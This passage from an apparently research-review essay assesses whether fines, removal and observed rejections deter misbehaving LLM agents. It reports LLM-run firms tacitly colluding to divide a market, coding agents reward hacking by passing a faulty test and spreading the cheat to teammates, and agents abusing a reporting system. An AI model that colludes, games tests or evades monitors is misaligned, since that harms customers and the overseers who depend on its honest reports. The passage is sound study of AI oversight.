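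One reason lost sales did not change behaviour may be that some models do not adjust their strategy from round to round. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had Qwen 2.5 models play ten rounds of a game in which four players decide how much to put into a common pool. People typically contribute about half their money at first and then give less, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose.

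The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but they did not cooperate less in a known final round, when the others could no longer respond. Teo concludes that they recognized the type of game and kept to one approach. An agent like that would be hard to deter with a penalty that takes effect in later rounds. However, Qwen 2.5 is an old model family, and Teo cites a benchmark in which 25 other models did stop cooperating in the last round.

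### Fines for dividing a market

Fines seemed to work much better in an experiment on collusion. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated two firms, each run by a language model, that repeatedly chose how much to produce of two goods. The firms could not communicate, but they could collude by each concentrating on one good and leaving the other to its rival. The researchers measured how far the firms divided the market compared with independent, profit-seeking firms.

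One study compared firms under no rules, firms whose instructions banned collusion, and firms under rules that a program enforced. Each arrangement had 90 runs, spread over six combinations of models.

| Arrangement | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50% | 71% |
| Written ban | 44% | 69% |
| Enforced rules | 6% | 24% |

The program looked for signs of collusion in the firms' output. It first issued a warning, then fined a firm 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and finally suspended it from the market. A firm that started competing again could earn credits that reduced its fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues based these sanctions on a version of Becker's condition.

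The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the fines, because they were combined with warnings, credits, suspensions and a notice in every round that gave each firm its status, the penalties it faced and how to recover. In Yang and colleagues' market, the penalty had little effect until a note linked the loss to the merchant's conduct. The notices may have had the same effect here.

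The threat of fines also usually failed to prevent the first offence. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, nearly five per run. Some of these actions may have been mistaken, but the firms seem mostly to have changed their behaviour only after a sanction. They may still have been responding to incentives, because a firm that has just paid a fine has good reason to expect another. But some harm happens before the fine, which would be unacceptable if the first violation did great damage.

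The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because the researchers judged the outcome by the same two measures the program monitored, concentration and specialization. Firms could have learned to avoid those patterns while keeping prices high in some other way. Their total profit was about 16% lower than that of firms under no rules, which suggests that they did compete more, but the fines account for part of that difference.

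The written ban failed, whereas clarified instructions ended cheating in Ozer and Nti's coding tasks. This may be because a coding agent gave up little by reporting a faulty test once its instructions called that acceptable, while a firm that stopped colluding gave up profit in every round. Okamoto and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation, because most of their models followed a clearly worded rule that nearly doubled the price of the toner.

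### Removing agents that break the rules

In Ye and Steinhardt's experiment, agents reported one another's violations, and the penalty was removal. The results measure how accurately different procedures removed violators, but they don't show whether the prospect of removal prevented violations. Ye and Steinhardt also tested a penalty for false reports.

In one procedure, a small language model checked each report and removed the accused agent if it confirmed the violation. A harsher version also removed the accuser if the model rejected the report. The harsher version needed less checking in 9 of 12 settings. It may have deterred false reports, but incapacitation explains the result equally well, because removed agents could not file any more reports.

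In a simulated market for chatbots, the harsher version was almost seven times as good as random removal at separating violators from compliant agents when the violators were instructed to abuse the reporting system. But it did worse than random removal when the violators came from a model trained on bad advice and insecure code. The penalty for false reports also removed honest agents, because they sometimes file inaccurate reports and the checker sometimes rejects accurate ones.

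The most reliable procedure never removed an agent for a false report. It gave each agent a reliability score,

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k* × (1 + 2 + … + *f*)),

where *v* is the number of its reports that the checker confirmed, *f* is the number it rejected and *k* sets the severity. With *k* at 3, the score starts at 0.67, then falls to 0.33 after one rejected report and 0.17 after two. Reports from an agent with a low score count for less, and eventually the system ignores them. This procedure came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. It can succeed without deterring anyone, because it discounts unreliable reports whether or not the agents that file them change their behaviour.

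### Seeing a teammate's cheat rejected

A penalty can also deter agents that only see another agent receive it. Sumer Vaid tested a mild version of this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), a set of 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, and they were told not to write code that passed it. When agents worked alone, 7% broke this rule. In teams with a shared record of past work, 33% broke it in the first round, when the record was still empty.

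Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. In terms of the model, the sentence raised the expected gain from cheating by making clear that cheating would succeed, although it did not permit it.

Teammates' behaviour had an even larger effect. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

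Seeing a teammate's cheat rejected did little to stop the observing agent from cheating. In the team experiments, however, the record also marked honest code as rejected if it failed the faulty test. If the same labels applied here, a rejected cheat fared no worse than honest work, so there was no detection gap and the theory would not predict any deterrence. A fairer test would reject the cheat, accept an honest report of the faulty test, and add a penalty for cheating alone. The $4,800 fine on another office in Okamoto and colleagues' experiment was closer to such a penalty, and that example raised compliance.
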